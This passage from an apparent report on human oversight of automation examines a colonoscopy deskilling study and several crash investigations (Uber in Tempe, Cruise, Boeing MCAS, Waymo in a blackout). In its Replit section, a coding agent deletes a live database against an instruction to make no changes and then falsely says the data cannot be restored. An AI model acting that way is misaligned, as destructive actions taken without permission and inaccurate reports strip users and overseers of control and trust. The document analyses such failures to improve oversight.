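A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that using a machine may weaken the reviewer's own skill, which was taken for granted in all the cases above. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who had begun to use such a system performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

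Four centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

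If the drop was a loss of skill, it happened remarkably fast. Because the study compared results before and after, anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Critics pointed to the workload. The number of examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, and a doctor in a hurry may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjustments for age and sex did not capture.

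The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. AI normally raises detection, so something else seems to have lowered the rate in both groups. Haste, a change in patients, or a loss of skill that affects doctors even when they use AI would explain this, but the study cannot establish which was the cause.

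A much better test would be to introduce AI at different centres at randomly chosen times, so that the centres still waiting show what happens over the same months without it. Such a test would be worthwhile because the effect may be large. If the whole drop was a loss of skill, doctors working without AI would miss the adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

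### When overrides helped

The Allegheny workers had an independent source of information, experience in using it and the authority to act on it. An override seems to be much less useful when any one of these is missing. Most of the bail judges had full authority but little reliable information beyond what the algorithm already used. The people who received Robodebt letters had the information but not the authority. The Michigan nurses could check individual patients but couldn't adjust the alarm, and the hospital's remedy was to switch it off.

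How the machine fails probably also matters. The Allegheny fault left the original records intact, so workers could find the correct information in one click. If the records themselves had been wrong, workers would have had only the telephone call to go on. Laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest that people judge less well when they have nothing to compare the machine's answer with.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared separate calls, and Angelova and colleagues compared separate hearings, but in practice the decisions are connected. The Allegheny tool uses a family's past contact with child welfare, so a needless investigation this year could raise the family's score next year. The next call worker would also find that investigation in the original records. A study that followed the same families through several calls could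 measure whether workers stop such an error or pass it on.

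## Accident and incident investigations

After an accident, investigators can often trace one error through every decision that followed it, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. Field studies seldom allow this. But investigators mostly study cases that ended badly, so their reports are much better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's data and cameras.

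The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to account for such pedestrians. The company had, however, trained its operators on a closed course to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

The first error came 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the software classified the woman as a vehicle. The classification then kept changing.

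| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
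| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its classification and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it usually treated the woman as standing still. When a vehicle or bicycle classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last moments, neither prediction indicated a need to brake.

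The error propagated inside the software, as each stage passed a wrong result to the next. Self-induced shift played little part, because the car's own actions had not made the scene less familiar.

The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

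The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at Uber's own maximum of 7 m/s² from the moment the software registered the danger would have cut that to about 18 mph. (This assumes that the brakes reached full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have removed most of the benefit.)

#### What the operator could have done

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up again about one second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. She would have had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from the moment the software first detected the pedestrian, more than five seconds before the impact. The average takeover time in driving studies is about half that. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid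 the crash or make it less severe.

Investigators found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, but Uber had made it more likely. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the last trip, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The investigators regarded such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

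About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but the errors that led to the crash didn't trigger one until it was too late to help.

After the crash, Uber changed both the software and the supervision. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer paused before emergency braking. Uber also put a second person back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other accidents, because the engineers already knew what it had to handle in this one.

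Uber also stopped disabling the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated that braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that a simpler, separate safeguard could have interrupted the chain of errors when neither the main software nor the operator did.

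### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both and drew safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both.

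The unusual input was a person thrown from one car into the path of the taxi. Just before the taxi hit her, she was so close that its bodywork hid most of her from its laser sensors.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the taxi's first impact with the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided any contact if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just after she landed in its lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the taxi had tracked her stopping in front of the Nissan, and that its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi's software could have treated either event as a warning.

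The error that led to the dragging came at the moment of contact, when the software recorded a side impact although the pedestrian was in front of the taxi. Cruise had programmed the taxi to respond to a side impact by pulling over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop. The taxi would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the location of the impact or the edge of the lane.

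The taxi moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software treated the mismatch between the wheels' rotation as a fault and stopped the car, although it never detected that someone was trapped. This simple check limited the harm after the more complex model of the street had failed. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

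Pulling over is normally a sensible precaution. Engineers call the intended result a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. Whether pulling over was safe depended on the pedestrian's location, which the software had already got wrong. A fallback action chosen by the same software is therefore not independent protection against its errors.

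#### Too late to refuse, and slow to report

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Notes from an internal review record that one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could hear bumps. The staff could tell that something was wrong, but nobody had asked them to approve the movement. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before it moved again. That requirement could have prevented the movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, too soon for anyone monitoring the car to intervene.

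Cruise was also slow to learn what had happened. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came from an engineer who examined the data at 3:45 the next morning. By then, staff had drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. At meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise's representatives tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings.

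California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the state said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The company also recalled its cars to change how they respond after a collision.

Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its review describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Exponent relied on data supplied by Cruise. Koopman based his timeline on the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm their findings.

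### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reading indicated that it was too high. MCAS followed a fixed rule written by Boeing's engineers rather than a learned model, so there was no training data for its inputs to differ from. The crashes are still a useful comparison because an automatic system kept acting on a false input while the pilots had to work out how to stop it.

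Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The pilots reversed the adjustment with switches on their controls, but after five seconds MCAS pushed the nose down again because the false reading remained.

This differs from the Uber and Cruise crashes, where one error led to another of a different kind. Here the errors were also strongly correlated, because once a faulty sensor has caused one wrong command, another is almost certain.

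The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, a high catch rate if each command is counted separately. But they needed to stop the errors at their source by using two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. Meanwhile, a stall warning was shaking the control column, and other instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds, and its pilot manuals had not explained MCAS before the first crash.

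The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at their speed they could not move the tail back by hand. The motor's power came back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Diagnosing the problem correctly was not enough, because the earlier commands had already put the aircraft in a state that was hard to recover from.

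Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and cannot overpower the pilots' control column. With these limits, safety depends less on how quickly pilots diagnose the fault. Regulators also required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

### A deleted database, 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts, including his exchanges with the agent, and a response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It still ran a command that wiped the database, then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

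These accounts establish the harmful action but not the first error. The agent said it had panicked after seeing empty query results. A language model can give a plausible explanation of an action that does not describe its actual cause, so the empty results may or may not have been the unusual input. To find out, investigators would need the full log, and preferably repeated runs from the same state with and without the empty results.

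Lemkin could not refuse the command, because the agent did not ask him first. The false statement about restoring the data was arguably a second error, and more dangerous for oversight. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. An agent without access to a live database cannot delete it, even if it disregards written instructions.

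### Waymo's taxis in a blackout, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and acknowledged that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers and added to congestion.

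In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had little trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, their requests rose far above the usual level, and cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others, including some that had parked out of the way. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals. The Commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

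A first error is hard to identify in any single car. Requesting confirmation at a dark junction is reasonable, and Waymo introduced the practice when its fleet was smaller. The mistake was relying on it when hundreds of cars might send requests at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The stationary cars then made the streets harder for other vehicles to navigate. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another, and that staff may have needed to free particular cars before others. The blackout was an external shift, but the fleet partly caused the jams that its cars met later, so that part of the shift was self-induced. Smith also suspects that poor handling of the queue made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would have.

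Remote staff could see a junction and answer a car's question about it, but only when that question reached the front of the queue. As the queue calculation showed, a backlog can grow within minutes when one event affects a whole fleet. Remote help also depends on a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake. During the outage, Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

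Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer human checks during a shift in outside conditions, so the change is an improvement only if the cars were nearly always right when they asked. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to control how companies use remote assistance. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address.

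Neither stopping nor pulling over is a safe response to every uncertainty. Cruise's taxi moved when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's taxis made the opposite mistake. In Smith's view, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane has not reached a minimal risk condition.

### Counting the accidents that people prevented

A crash investigation, however detailed, cannot establish how many errors operators caught. Suppose two fleets each have one fatal crash in a year. In the first, the cars made 100 dangerous errors and operators caught 99 of them. In the second, the cars made one dangerous error and the operator missed it. The two crash reports could be identical, even though the catch rates were 99% and zero.

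Successful interventions are usually discovered only by chance. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut power to the tail's motor and landed safely at their destination. Investigators examined that flight closely because the next one crashed; otherwise, it might have been recorded only in a maintenance log.

Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In a similar case among the other four, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. The operator may have prevented a much worse collision, but the event was listed only because the swerve led to a smaller one.

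Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. That number helps in calculating a crash rate, but it does not show how often operators had to take over to avoid danger. When operators took over, they could use a tablet to label the event as either potentially hazardous or odd but harmless. Counting the events labelled potentially hazardous would give a closer estimate, but each label still depended on a judgement that the operator had ten seconds to record, often while driving.

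California has for years collected *disengagement* counts from companies that test self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system switches the automation off. A low count could come from a good car, an easy route or an inattentive driver. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, could have lowered her count before the crash by looking at her phone, because she would have been less likely to notice when she needed to take over.

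Remote-assistance data have a related problem. The Commission counts a stop of two minutes or more if the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it is not always possible to tell whether the help was necessary without an expert's review of each stop. The objection is fair, but it also means that the 1,593 stops should not be counted as 1,593 errors that people corrected. If an employee confirms a plan that was already right, the confirmation takes time but prevents no error.

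A better count would compare what the person decided with what the car would otherwise have done. Suppose remote staff answer 1,000 requests for help and reject the car's plan in 20. Engineers then simulate all 1,000 plans and find that seven would have caused a collision. If staff rejected five of those seven, they caught 71% of the dangerous plans, and their other 15 rejections were unnecessary. This rate leaves out dangerous errors for which the car never asked for help, so engineers would also have to replay a sample of ordinary driving. Uber and Volvo ran simulations of this sort for the Tempe crash, in which the human intervened too late.
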